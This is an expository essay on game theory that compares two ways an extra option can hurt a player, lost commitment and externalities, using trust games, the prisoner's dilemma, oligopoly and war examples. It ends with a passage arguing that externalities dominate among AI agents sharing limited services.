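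Conitzer also considers a follower who can tell only whether the leader has chosen from the first two options or the last two. The leader can no longer credibly promise to choose *b*, because she would gain by switching to *a* and the follower would not notice. She now does best by choosing *a* and *d* half the time each, which gives her 3.5. Partial observation preserves part of the value of commitment, and how much depends on which broken promises the follower could detect.

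The economist Kyle Bagwell raised a more serious objection in 1995, arguing that even a tiny chance of a mistaken observation can destroy the whole advantage of commitment. Suppose that in the trust game the trustee first makes an irrevocable choice between sharing and keeping everything, and the investor then gets a report of his choice that is correct 99 percent of the time. If he were certain to share in equilibrium, she would know this, dismiss any report to the contrary as an error, and invest whatever the report said. But then he would do better to keep everything. In the only equilibrium without randomized choices, he keeps everything, she always declines, and both get 1.

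Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that randomized choices can preserve the advantage. The trust game has another equilibrium, in which the trustee shares about 98 percent of the time. The investor always invests after a favorable report and about half the time after an unfavorable one. After an unfavorable report, there is a one-in-three chance that he has chosen to share, so investing and declining are equally good for her. Sharing and keeping give him the same payoff, about 2.99, which is only slightly less than the 3 he would get with perfect observation.

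An equilibrium without trust also exists, so this one doesn't guarantee that the investor will trust the trustee. It also seems odd that a trustee would keep the money 2 percent of the time when he gains nothing by it. He does so only because, if he always shared, the investor would stop paying attention to the reports.

But the investor has another reason to heed the report if she is unsure what kind of trustee she faces. Suppose 2 percent of trustees always keep everything, 1 percent always share, and the rest maximize their own payoff. An unfavorable report would be just enough to make her decline even if all the rest shared, and a favorable one would persuade her to invest even if none of them did. A payoff-maximizing trustee therefore gets 2.98 by sharing and 1.04 by keeping everything, so he shares. This is now the only equilibrium, and it requires no randomizing. Bagwell's argument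 depends on the investor being so sure of the trustee's choice that no report could change her mind, and a small share of unusual trustees is enough to make her respond to the report.

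## How to tell the two mechanisms apart

A player can lose the same amount through either mechanism. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, a player starts with 3, would get 5 if the other player kept playing as before, and ends up with 1. The drop from 5 to 1 has a different cause in each game, so it needs a different remedy.

### Splitting the change into steps

Suppose everyone in a game gains an option, but in stages. At first only one player has it, and the others act as before. Any change in her payoff is her private gain. Then the others find out that she has the option and respond. We can call the resulting change in her payoff the commitment effect. Finally, the others get the option as well, and the further change in her payoff is the externality effect. The three amounts add up to the total change in her payoff.

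The private gain is never negative, because as long as nobody else changes their behavior, the player with the extra option can ignore it if she doesn't want it. The commitment effect and the externality effect can each be positive or negative.

The table applies the split to the earlier examples. The figures are payoffs, except for the driver's, which are costs.

| | Before the option | Others act as before | Others respond | Others have it too |
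|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma player** | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Driver with a bridge (cost)** | 300 | 190 | 190 | 360 |
| **Trustee** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Incumbent firm** | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **Central bank** | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The whole fall from 5 to 1 in the prisoner's dilemma is an externality effect, while the whole fall in the trust game is a commitment effect. The last two columns are the same for the trustee, the incumbent and the bank because no one else can have their option. For instance, the trustee can keep someone else's money, but the investor has no one else's money to keep.

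The commitment effect is zero in the prisoner's dilemma partly because a player who can only cooperate has no way to respond. The drivers are a better example because when only one of them can use the bridge, the other 17 can still choose between two routes, but none of them would gain by switching.

### Four tests

The split requires payoffs for situations that may never occur, and outside textbook examples we seldom know them. Four questions need less information.

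We can ask whether the option would still hurt if nobody knew that anyone else had it. A trustee whose option is secret gets 5, so his loss disappears. If all 18 drivers could use the bridge and each believed she was the only one, they would all cross it and pay 360 as before. If the harm remains when the option is secret, it comes from other people's use of the option.

This test works only if the other players are sure that the player lacks the option. If an investor can't see whether a trustee can keep the money but suspects that most trustees can, she still won't invest. Hiding only the player's choice isn't enough either, as the traveler's dilemma shows.

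Another test is whether the option would hurt a player known to be the only one who has it. It would hurt the trustee, the incumbent and the bank, but not a driver or a player in the prisoner's dilemma.

Keeping the option secret prevents the others from responding to it but lets them have it too, whereas giving it openly to one player removes their access but lets them respond. Both tests can miss the harm when the option also brings a private gain. Suppose the private gain is 4 and the commitment and externality effects are −3 each. A sole holder gains 1, because only the commitment effect applies. If everyone has the option secretly, each player also gains 1, provided the externality effect is the same size there. But when everyone has the option and everyone knows it, both effects apply and each player loses 2.

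Whether anyone uses the extra option in equilibrium doesn't reliably distinguish the two mechanisms, though it is often the easiest thing to observe. The drivers use the bridge and are hurt by externalities, while the trustee never keeps the money and is hurt by lost commitment. But lost commitment can also hurt players who do use the option. The central bank inflates every year and the incumbent cooperates with its new competitor, and both lose because others foresaw what they would do.

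An unused option can also do harm without any loss of commitment. Suppose two neighbors each own goods worth 3, and each becomes able to steal goods worth 2 from the other. A lock costs 1 and prevents theft. Both buy locks, nobody steals, and each ends up with 2. If only one neighbor could steal, the other would buy a lock, and the one who could steal would still have 3. She loses 1 because her neighbor can steal too, so the split counts this as an externality effect.

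Some unused options are harmless. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) assumes that play doesn't change when a strictly dominated option is removed, meaning one that is worse for its holder than some other option whatever the other players do. "Keep everything" is not strictly dominated, because the trustee would choose it if the investor gave him the chance. The assumption is less safe when a player can commit. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that some dominated options don't affect equilibrium payoffs but can raise a leader's payoff. In Conitzer's patrol example, the leader did best by sometimes choosing a strictly dominated option.

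The most practical test is whether a player would gain by visibly giving up the option while the others kept it. The trustee would, but drivers and prisoner's dilemma players would end up even worse off, so they need to give it up together. *Changing the Game* (2026) describes an institutional designer who removes defection from both players' options, which leaves mutual cooperation as the only possible outcome. If the designer removed it from only one player's options, the other would still defect.

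| | Drivers | Trustee | Central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful even if secret?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Harmful to a known sole holder?** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Used in equilibrium?** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Does giving it up alone help?** | No | Yes | Yes |

Businesses sometimes give up options on their own. Tirole (1988), in *The Theory of Industrial Organization*, discusses a model by Gelman and Salop in which a new firm enters a market on a small scale so that a large established firm will tolerate it. If someone opens a small, cheap hotel next to a big one, the big hotel may do better by taking the guests the small one has no room for than by cutting the price of all its rooms. A new hotel with room for everyone could not expect the big one to leave its prices alone.

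Another of Tirole's examples is a promise to refund earlier customers if the price later falls. In the 1960s and early 1970s, General Electric and Westinghouse made this promise to buyers of turbine generators, covering price cuts within six months of a sale. The promise makes a price cut expensive, so a rival expects the firm's price to stay high and raises its own. In the model Tirole presents, a firm gains from making the promise even if its rival does not. Customers pay higher prices as a result. The two companies ended the practice in a settlement to avoid antitrust action.

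Tirole adds that such promises are uncommon, even though they look profitable. They can attract new competitors, and each firm would rather have the other make the promise. So a player may pass the renunciation test and still wait for another player to make the promise first.

### When the order changes the answer

We calculate the split by first giving the option to the player whose payoff we are tracking. If the others get it first, the size of each effect can change, as it did for the drivers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the externality effect changes from −4 to −3 and the private gain from 2 to 1. The commitment effect is zero in both orders.

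In the traveler's dilemma, the order in which the travelers gain options changes which mechanism accounts for the loss. In the version with claims from 2 to 100, both travelers receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, 2 passes from the higher claimant to the lower one. If both can claim only 100, each gets 100. If one traveler gains the full range of claims first, she claims 99 and gets 101, because the other can't respond. When he gains the full range too, both claim 2. Her payoff drops by 99, and the whole drop is an externality from his new options.

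Now suppose he gains the full range first. He claims 99, and she gets 97, a loss of 3. When she gains the full range too, she could claim 98 and get 100 if he kept claiming 99. But he foresees that she will undercut him, and they both end up claiming 2. She gets 2 instead of that 100, and this time the difference of 98 is a commitment effect.

The four tests also disagree in the traveler's dilemma. A traveler who alone has the full range of claims gains 1, which points to an externality. But if each traveler secretly had the full range, both would claim 99 and lose only 1, which points to lost commitment. So does the fact that a traveler could raise her payoff from 2 to 97 by giving up every claim except 100.

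Both calculations are correct. The travelers end up at 2 only because each can undercut and expects the other to, so neither traveler's ability to claim less explains the loss by itself. Averaging over the two orders gives an externality effect of −51 and a commitment effect of −49, but these averages don't help anyone decide what to do. For that, the order should match the decision. A traveler deciding whether to restrict her own claims should take the other's range as given, and will find a large commitment effect. An airline that has accepted only claims of 100 and is considering letting one passenger claim less should start with both passengers limited to 100, and will find that the first passenger allowed to claim less is no worse off.

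### A profitable contract that lowers profits

A player can also lose when an option he already has improves. Gaining an option is an extreme case of this, because a missing option is much like one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. In one example in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, two players each decide whether to factor a number. The first has only an ordinary computer, so factoring takes more effort than it is worth to him. The other player knows this and does the factoring. If factoring becomes effortless for the first player, the game gains two more equilibria, and he can no longer count on the other player to do the work.

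Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, studied how a firm's actions in one market change its competitors' behavior in another. In the case Tirole describes, a firm competes with a rival in one market and is a monopolist in a second. If demand rises in the second market, the firm's total profit can fall.

In a numerical version, two firms sell the same product at home, where the price in dollars is 120 minus their combined output. Producing *q* units costs a firm *q*²/2 dollars, so each unit costs more than the one before. The firms choose their quantities at the same time. In equilibrium, each produces 30 units, the price is $60, and each makes a profit of $1,350.

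One firm then gains the option to sell as much as it likes abroad for $35 a unit. If its rival kept making 30 units, the firm would sell 27.5 units at home and 7.5 abroad, and earn $1,368.75. It would sell less at home because exporting raises the cost of making one more unit from $30 to $35.

But the rival knows about the exports and expects the firm to sell less at home, so it raises its own output to 31. The firm then sells 27 units at home and 8 abroad, and earns $1,341.50. The private gain is $18.75 and the commitment effect is −$27.25, so the option costs the firm $8.50.

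The firm's loss in this case comes from lost commitment, but it is easy to mistake for an externality because the firm uses its new option and the rival's extra output lowers the home price. The rival has no access to the foreign market and sells more only because it foresees what the firm will do. If the firm could keep its exports secret, it would earn $1,368.75, and if it could visibly give them up, it would earn $1,350 again.

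The loss also depends on how good the option is. At a foreign price of $40 instead of $35, the firm would earn $1,376, and the private gain would outweigh the loss from the rival's response. In this market, the option hurts the firm only if the foreign price is between $30 and about $37.

If the rival can also sell abroad for $35, both firms earn about $1,415. The externality effect is therefore positive, at about $74, because the rival sells less at home when it exports. But each firm would earn $1,441.50 if it visibly gave up exporting while the other continued, and it would also gain by giving up exporting if the other already had. If both give it up, each earns $1,350 again. Both firms therefore have a reason to give up an option that they would both be better off keeping, whereas the drivers keep the bridge even though they would all be better off without it.

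### Direct and strategic effects

Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, developed a general way to analyze such cases. In the version in Tirole's textbook, firm 1 chooses an investment *K*, firm 2 observes it, and then both firms choose an action, such as a price or a quantity. If firm 2 stays in the market, a small increase in *K* changes firm 1's profit Π₁ by

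dΠ₁/d*K* = ∂Π₁/∂*K* + (∂Π₁/∂*x*₂) × (d*x*₂/d*K*),

where *x*₂ is firm 2's action. The first term is the direct effect of the investment. The second is the strategic effect, which is the change in firm 2's action multiplied by what that change is worth to firm 1. The formula has no term for firm 1's own later action. Firm 1 is already choosing the best action it can, so a tiny adjustment makes almost no difference to its profit.

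Tirole points out that the direct effect would exist even if firm 2 could not observe the investment, which is another form of the secrecy test. The direct effect corresponds roughly to the private gain, and the strategic effect to the commitment effect.

The match isn't exact. Unlike a private gain, the direct effect can be negative, because a firm can't ignore an investment it has already paid for. The strategic effect is also a little broader than the commitment effect. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, one firm's advertising can change demand for the other firm's product, and the other firm may then change its price simply for that reason.

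The formula has no counterpart to the externality effect because only firm 1 invests. Tirole cautions that his test for whether a firm invests more than it would in secret does not carry over to cases where both firms invest. One firm's investment can make the other's less worthwhile.

The approach is most useful for predicting whether a rival's response will help or hurt the investing firm. That depends on whether the investment makes the firm tougher or softer toward its rival, and on how the rival reacts. Bulow and colleagues called the firms' actions strategic substitutes if a rival becomes less aggressive when a firm becomes more aggressive, and strategic complements if the rival becomes more aggressive too. The table gives the strategic effect on the investing firm when its rival stays in the market.

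| | Rival backs off from aggression | Rival responds in kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes the firm tougher** | Gain | Loss |
| **Investment makes the firm softer** | Loss | Gain |

Exports make the firm in the example softer at home, because they raise the cost of supplying its home customers. The firms compete by choosing quantities, so the rival expands. If they competed on price and sold slightly different products, the same exports would lead the firm to charge more at home. The rival would usually raise its price too, which would help the firm. The results reverse if producing more makes each further unit cheaper. Exports then make the firm tougher at home, which helps it when firms choose quantities and hurts it when they choose prices.

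To tell whether an option is harmful, we need to know which way others will respond, not just that they will respond. Rivals usually back off when firms compete on quantities and respond in kind when they compete on prices, but Tirole describes this as a presumption with exceptions. The response can also depend on whether the rival is already in the market. Lower production costs may provoke a price war with an existing competitor but discourage a new one from entering.

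### How often removing an option helps

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?*, tries to measure how common such harm is. It used a program to generate random two-player games, with every payoff drawn between 0 and 1, and find all the equilibria of each game. The program then removed one of the first player's options and found the equilibria again. It treated all the equilibria of a game as equally likely, and counted a removal as an improvement for a player if that player's average payoff rose.

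Removing an option helped the player who lost it in some games, usually less than a third, and helped the other player in about half. The player who lost an option benefited most often when both players had many options, such as six each, and seldom benefited when he had many and the other player had few.

The program in effect runs the renunciation test on thousands of invented games, so it measures lost commitment and not externalities. The post mentions the Braess paradox as another case in which removing options helps people, but the program could not have detected this case because it removes an option from only one player.

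Weighting the equilibria equally also affects the count. In the version of Chicken with payoffs of 1, 2 and 4 in its three equilibria, the first driver's average is 2⅓. Throwing out the steering wheel guarantees him 4, so the program would record an improvement, though he might have got 4 anyway. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* acknowledges that it is hard to judge how players settle on one of several equilibria, and there is little reason to think that they pick one at random.

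When each player has only two options, most of the apparent benefit of removing one depends on how we weight the equilibria. The original run left out these games, but they are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose we remove one of a player's two options at random. In one game in 24, the original game has a single equilibrium and the removal raises her payoff. Half of these cases have the structure of the trust game. In at least another one in 16, the original game has three equilibria and the removal raises her average equilibrium payoff.

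A more basic problem, raised by another reader, is that real payoffs are not random, so the result seems to depend heavily on which games people actually face. In the simulation, how good an outcome is for one player is unrelated to how good it is for the other. If one player's gain were always the other's loss, removing an option would never help the player who lost it. Trade, lending and employment mix shared and opposing interests in particular ways, and the trust game's structure is far more common there than among random games. Only one in 144 random two-by-two games is a prisoner's dilemma, but that is not an estimate of how often people face one.

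People also choose deliberately which options to give up. A borrower who pledges her house as collateral gives up the one option that worries the lender, defaulting and keeping the house. Even if removing a typical option would hurt her, removing that one may get her the loan.

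## Whether the two mechanisms are really one

A borrower can reassure her lender by pledging her house. The 18 drivers could also solve their problem by all signing a binding agreement to stay off the bridge. If both problems arise from the lack of a binding promise, harm from externalities may just be a kind of lost commitment.

1. People who can bargain at no cost, and bind themselves to whatever they agree on, never settle for an outcome if another one would be better for all of them.
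2. The drivers all cross the bridge, although closing it would save each of them 60.
3. The drivers therefore can't bargain at no cost, or can't bind themselves.
4. So their loss is a failure of commitment, like the trustee's.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because people who can bind themselves may still fail to reach an agreement. Step 1 also covers less than it seems to.

### What free bargaining can fix

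Step 1 comes from an argument about straying cattle. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) supposed that two steers destroy $3 worth of a neighboring farmer's crops each year and three destroy $6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. Suppose it is worth $2 to the cattle-raiser. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he won't keep it. If it doesn't, the farmer can pay him between $2 and $3 to give it up. He keeps two steers either way, and the law affects only who pays. In a history of this result, Medema (2020) states it as a theorem that rational people will use resources efficiently if transactions cost nothing, whoever holds the rights at the start.

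On the road network, free bargaining would do slightly better than closing the bridge. The drivers would let two, three or four of them cross and have those few compensate the rest, which would bring the average cost to just under 298.

Efficient bargaining doesn't protect everyone, though. If the third steer is worth $4 to the cattle-raiser and he doesn't have to pay for the damage, he keeps it and the farmer loses $3. Binding promises wouldn't change this, because the farmer would offer at most $3 for him to give up the steer. Step 1 therefore applies to options that hurt everyone, but not to options that hurt some people and help others more.

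Coase himself called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the others keep to it. He noted that government regulation may cost less than a private agreement when smoke from a factory affects a vast number of people. AI agents might do some of this work at low cost, but cost isn't the only obstacle to bargaining.

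Suppose the drivers can sign a contract that binds each signer to stay off the bridge. If 17 sign, the remaining driver pays 190 if she crosses and 300 if she signs too, so every driver would like to be the one who doesn't sign. A contract that takes effect only when all 18 have signed solves this problem, since refusing would then cost a driver 60. But each driver can then demand a large payment for her signature, because the other 17 would lose 1,020 between them without it.

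Private information can also prevent an agreement. Suppose the farmer can make the cattle-raiser one final offer, and thinks the third steer is equally likely to be worth $0.50 or $2.50 to the cattle-raiser. An offer of $2.50 always succeeds and leaves the farmer $0.50 better off. An offer of $0.50 succeeds half the time and leaves him $1.25 better off on average, so he makes the lower offer. Half the time the steer stays, although removing it would save more than it cost and the courts would enforce any agreement to remove it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves that efficient outcomes are still possible in such cases if each side can make both its promises and its disclosures depend on the other's, which takes much more than the ability to keep one's word.

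The argument also applies too broadly. People who could bargain freely and bind themselves would avoid every outcome that is worse for all of them, whatever its cause. If we call every such outcome a failure of commitment, the term no longer helps anyone decide what to do about a particular one.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Even when two people know everything about each other, the two kinds of harm require different promises to fix. The trustee gains just by promising to share, but a prisoner's dilemma player who alone gives up defecting lowers her payoff from 1 to 0. No other unconditional promise would help her either, because the other player does best by defecting whatever she has promised to do.

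*Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) gives a game that looks like the prisoner's dilemma but tempts only one player. Each cell lists the first player's payoff first.

| | Second player chooses a | Second player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first player does better with *b* whatever the second player does, so the second player also chooses *b*, and each gets 1. If the first player gives up *b*, the second player prefers *a*, and each gets 2. Only the first player has to commit, because the second wants to choose *a* whenever the first does, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player wants to defect when the other cooperates.

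A conditional commitment, in which each player promises to cooperate if the other is bound likewise, would help in the prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary contract works this way. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how computer programs could do the same without a court. Each player writes a program that will choose for her and can read the other program's text, and a computer runs both. For example, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and otherwise defects.

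The computer finds that the two texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ, so her opponent's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only her own program, so the two programs are in equilibrium. The players play the game only once, and neither has to trust the other.

Tennenholtz extended this to any number of players and any game. The players all submit the same program, which contains a joint plan. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others do whatever limits her payoff most. This kind of equilibrium can support any outcome the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets at least as much as she could get when punished this way.

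Both players submitting programs that always defect would also be an equilibrium. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, give a reason to expect the better equilibrium. In their example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer or act alone. A tough lawyer always defects, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Lawyers know each other's type and cost almost nothing. With the payoffs used here, the row player gets the following amounts.

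| | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other cooperates alone | Other defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hires flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Hires tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperates alone** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defects alone** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and it is better if the other person hires one too. A conditional promise avoids the risk of getting 0 that comes with simply promising to cooperate.

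But conditional promises can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in the prisoner's dilemma promises to match the other's choice, and the second promises to do the opposite of the first, they can't both keep their promises. If both promise to match, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or both defecting, so the promises don't determine what they do. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each promise depend on the other side's promise rather than on its final choice, as Tennenholtz's programs do.

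Tennenholtz's programs have a different weakness. If two programmers write the same rule but one adds a blank line, the texts differ and both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria very brittle. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, so that two programs that behave the same way get the same treatment.

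Sometimes one person's conditional promise is enough to get both players to cooperate. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma ten times, and one visibly binds herself to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other's previous choice. The other does best by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round. The player who committed gets 27 instead of the 10 she would get if both always defected. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) likewise found that letting players give up strategies can lead to efficiency in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Repetition makes this possible because one player can respond to what the other has already done. When the game is played once and both choose at the same time, both have to make a promise.

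The objection is right that some kind of binding promise could prevent either harm, but the cases differ in who has to make it. The trustee can solve his problem by making a promise himself, whereas the prisoner's dilemma players need promises from each other, and the drivers need 18 promises.

### Whether lost commitment is really an externality

We can also make the reverse objection, that commitment-driven harm might be just a kind of externality. The investor's refusal hurts the trustee only through its effect on his payoff. She ignores that effect when she decides, so it is an externality by the usual definition.

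The two mechanisms differ in whether others hurt a player by using the new option or by using one they already had. The drivers hurt each other by crossing the new bridge, while the investor hurts the trustee by declining to invest, which the investor could always do. In both cases, a player loses from other people's responses only because those responses affect her, but that is true of every loss in game theory, so it doesn't show that the two mechanisms are the same.

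If each player cared as much about the other's payoff as about her own, prisoner's dilemma players would cooperate, because cooperating always leads to the higher combined payoff. In the trust game, the investor would invest and the trustee would share, since that gives them 6 in total. Perfect concern for others would prevent both harms, just as perfect bargaining would, but neither result shows that the harms have the same cause. If only the investor cared about the total, she would invest even in a trustee who planned to keep everything, because the total would be 5 instead of 2. The trustee would no longer suffer from his option, but the investor would end up with 0, whereas a promise from the trustee would give each of them 3.

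### If everyone can give up options

Most people can't write programs that read each other, but they can often give up options. Economists have studied what happens when all the players can do this before a game. In Renou's version, the players simultaneously choose which options to keep, then play the game with those.

This freedom solves the trustee's problem but not the prisoner's dilemma. Neither player gains by being the only one to give up defecting. If both gave it up, either could do better by keeping the option and using it. So mutual defection remains the only result.

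A similar limit applies to a wide class of games in which each of two players chooses a number from a range. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) assume that each player's payoff has a single peak, so moving away from her best choice always makes her worse off. They prove that, whatever options the players give up, at least one of them makes a best response in the original game, so mutual restraint, where both would like to deviate, is impossible. This holds even if the players give up options over several rounds, and the outcomes are almost never fully efficient.

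Their example is tax competition between two countries that want to attract the same capital. In a simple version, a country that sets its tax at *t* while the other sets *s* collects *t* × (12 − 2*t* + *s*). In equilibrium both choose 4 and collect 32. If both chose 6, each would collect 36. Suppose one country passes a law that prevents it from going below about 4.29. The other then raises its tax to about 4.07. Both gain, but the country with the law gains less, collecting 32.14 while the other collects 33.15. Most of the possible gain requires both countries to raise their taxes further than either would choose on its own.

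In other games, a series of separate steps can achieve what no single step can. Ishii describes a game in which each player has five options, labeled *a* to *e*. For each step, the table shows what the players would get if they gave up no more options after it.

| Step | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| **No one gives up anything** | 1 | 1 |
| **First player gives up e** | 2 | 2 |
| **Second player gives up d and e** | 3 | 4 |
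| **First player gives up c and d** | 6 | 5 |
| **Second player gives up b and c** | 9 | 10 |

Each step helps the player who takes it and makes the next step worthwhile for the other, so the players need no joint agreement. At the end, each player would like one of her old options back, as she would after giving up defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma has no such intermediate steps. Each player has only one option to give up, and giving it up lowers her payoff by 1.

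*Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies players who take turns giving up options. The players can reach good outcomes that a commitment by one player alone could not produce. The paper proves that if players can give up only whole options, deciding which outcomes they can reach is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. But if they can also give up particular ways of randomizing, every desirable combination of payoffs becomes possible.

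To see why randomizing helps, suppose each prisoner's dilemma player can limit her probability of defecting. Each round, both lower their limits by a third, from 1 to 2/3, then 4/9, and so on. If either refuses, the process stops and each defects as often as her limit allows. If both continue, their payoffs approach 3. A player who refuses in the first round can still always defect, but she gets only about 2.33 because the other can still defect with probability 2/3. Refusing in a later round also gives her less than 3. If the players instead tried to give up defection in a single step, each could get 5 by refusing while the other went ahead. Small steps reduce that temptation, much as Schelling's small installments did.

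This works only if there is no known last round. In a known last round neither player would lower her limit, so neither would lower it in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Such limits are also hard to verify. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) notes that people can check afterwards whether both sides kept a promise not to take certain actions. But a single defection doesn't show whether a player defected more often than her limit allows.

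### Paying others to hold back

Players can also bind themselves to make payments. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that this can make cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, suppose each player pledges to pay the other slightly more than 2 if the other cooperates. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 but pays more than 2 and receives nothing, so she ends up with less than 3.

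A pledge also helps when only one player can make one. She can promise to pay the other player slightly more than 1 if he cooperates. He expects her to defect, but he prefers the payment to the 1 he would get by defecting too, so he cooperates and she gets almost 4. One player can therefore gain from committing alone in a prisoner's dilemma, if she can pay the other to cooperate. Her pledge stops him from harming her, but she still harms him by defecting, so their combined payoff is 5 rather than 6.

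Players can use the same power to get their own way. In a version of Chicken that Geffner and colleagues describe, the best outcome for the pair is for the first driver to swerve and the second to go straight, which gives them 1 and 2 respectively. The first driver pledges to pay the second 20 if this happens. Swerving while the second goes straight would now be worse for her than a crash, so she will certainly go straight. The second driver therefore swerves, and they get 2 and 0. The first driver never pays, but her pledge reduces the pair's total from 3 to 2.

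Geffner and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the players make small pledges over many rounds, with a limit on how much they can pledge in each round, and continue only if everyone agrees. If anyone departs from the plan, the others can stop and return to the original equilibrium. This threat remains effective because no one can change the game much in one round. With a few exceptions, the players can then reach any outcome that has the highest possible total payoff and is better for everyone than the original equilibrium.

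### Commitments that collide

The freedom to give up options is an extra option, so it can also do harm. In Chicken, a driver gets 4 if only he can throw out his steering wheel. If both drivers can, and they do so at the same moment, they crash and each get 0.

The risk is large even if both drivers know about it. Suppose that when both keep their wheels, they randomize as before and each expects 2. They then face a second game of Chicken over whether to throw out the wheel. If neither has a reason to expect the other to give way, each throws it out with probability two thirds. They crash about 47 percent of the time instead of 25 percent, and each expects only 1⅓. The loss is an externality, because a driver gains if only he can throw out his wheel and loses only when the other driver can too.

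Conditional commitments would let the drivers avoid this. If both submitted a program that swerves when the other program is identical and otherwise goes straight, each would get 3. The threat to go straight supports this cooperation, but if one driver instead submitted a program that always goes straight, the cars would crash.

Limited commitment power can hurt even when only one player has it. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, consider a firm that must restrict its output to one of two sets of quantities before it competes with a rival. In one equilibrium of their example, the firm earns about a third less than it would if it couldn't restrict itself. It doesn't switch to the other set because the rival would then expect it to produce very little, and would produce more itself. The firm would avoid this loss if it could also choose to keep all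 its options.

The freedom to give up options may not produce a good result, even when it is harmless. In the games that Bade and colleagues study, every original equilibrium survives, because each player can give up everything except her part in it. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) finds an exception in games where the players mainly need to coordinate. If giving up an option slightly lowers a player's payoff, and players can also rule out further commitments, the only result is the one that is best for both, and they reach it without giving up anything. But the difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma isn't coordination, since both players already know which outcome they would prefer to mutual defection.

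### A weapon that does harm in both ways

An arms build-up can involve both mechanisms. Suppose two equally strong countries divide a territory worth 100 according to their chances of winning a war over it, so each gets 50. A war would cost each of them 20. A new weapon costs 5 and takes a year to build. If only one country had it, that country would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war and could claim territory worth 80 without fighting.

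If only the first country can build the weapon and its rival doesn't know this, the first country ends up with 75 and the rival with 20. Now suppose the rival knows, but can't see whether the first country is building the weapon. If the rival waits, the first country will build it, leaving the rival with 20. If the rival attacks at once, while they are still equally strong, it can expect 50 − 20 = 30. So it attacks, and both countries get 30. The first country never builds the weapon, but being able to build it lowers its payoff from 50 to 30. It would get 50 again if it visibly gave up the weapon.

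Both countries would prefer peace with a guaranteed 40 each to this war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained preventive war by the lack of such a guarantee, since a country that is about to become stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) emphasized large, rapid shifts in power. In the example, the rival attacks because it would lose 30 by waiting and only 20 by fighting. If the weapon raised the first country's chances to only 65 percent, the rival would lose 15 by waiting and would not attack. The first country would then get 60, so the option would help it.

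If both countries can build the original weapon equally fast, neither attacks. Building is better for each country whatever the other does, so both build and each ends up with 45, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A country that gave up the weapon alone would have to accept 20 or attack first for 30. Both have to give it up to get back to 50.

Now suppose both can build the weapon, but the first country will finish early enough to impose a new division before its rival catches up. The rival again attacks, and both get 30. The first country gains nothing by giving up the weapon alone, because it would then have to attack its rival for the same reason. But it could visibly delay its program until neither side had a lead, which would raise its payoff from 30 to 45 without any promise from the rival. It could gain the remaining 5 only if both countries stopped building.

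## The case that externalities matter more among AI agents

AI agents, software that carries out tasks for people with little supervision, often have far less information about one another than rival countries, which watch each other's weapons programs closely. Thousands of agents may use the same website or server, each for a different client and possibly with no information about which others are there.

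The argument that externalities matter more than lost commitment among AI agents has three premises: many agents share limited resources, a new capability reaches most of them at about the same time, and each agent affects the others too little for anyone to respond to what that one agent can do. If all three are true, agents' losses come mainly from everyone using the capability, rather than from others anticipating what an agent will do with it.

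### Numbers, timing and size

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come close to making this argument in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They describe many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service with a limit on total requests. Each assistant can send as many requests as its user would like, or hold back to keep the service fast for everyone. If too many send a lot, they all wait longer. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to negotiate. Willis and colleagues also mention a real case in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down.

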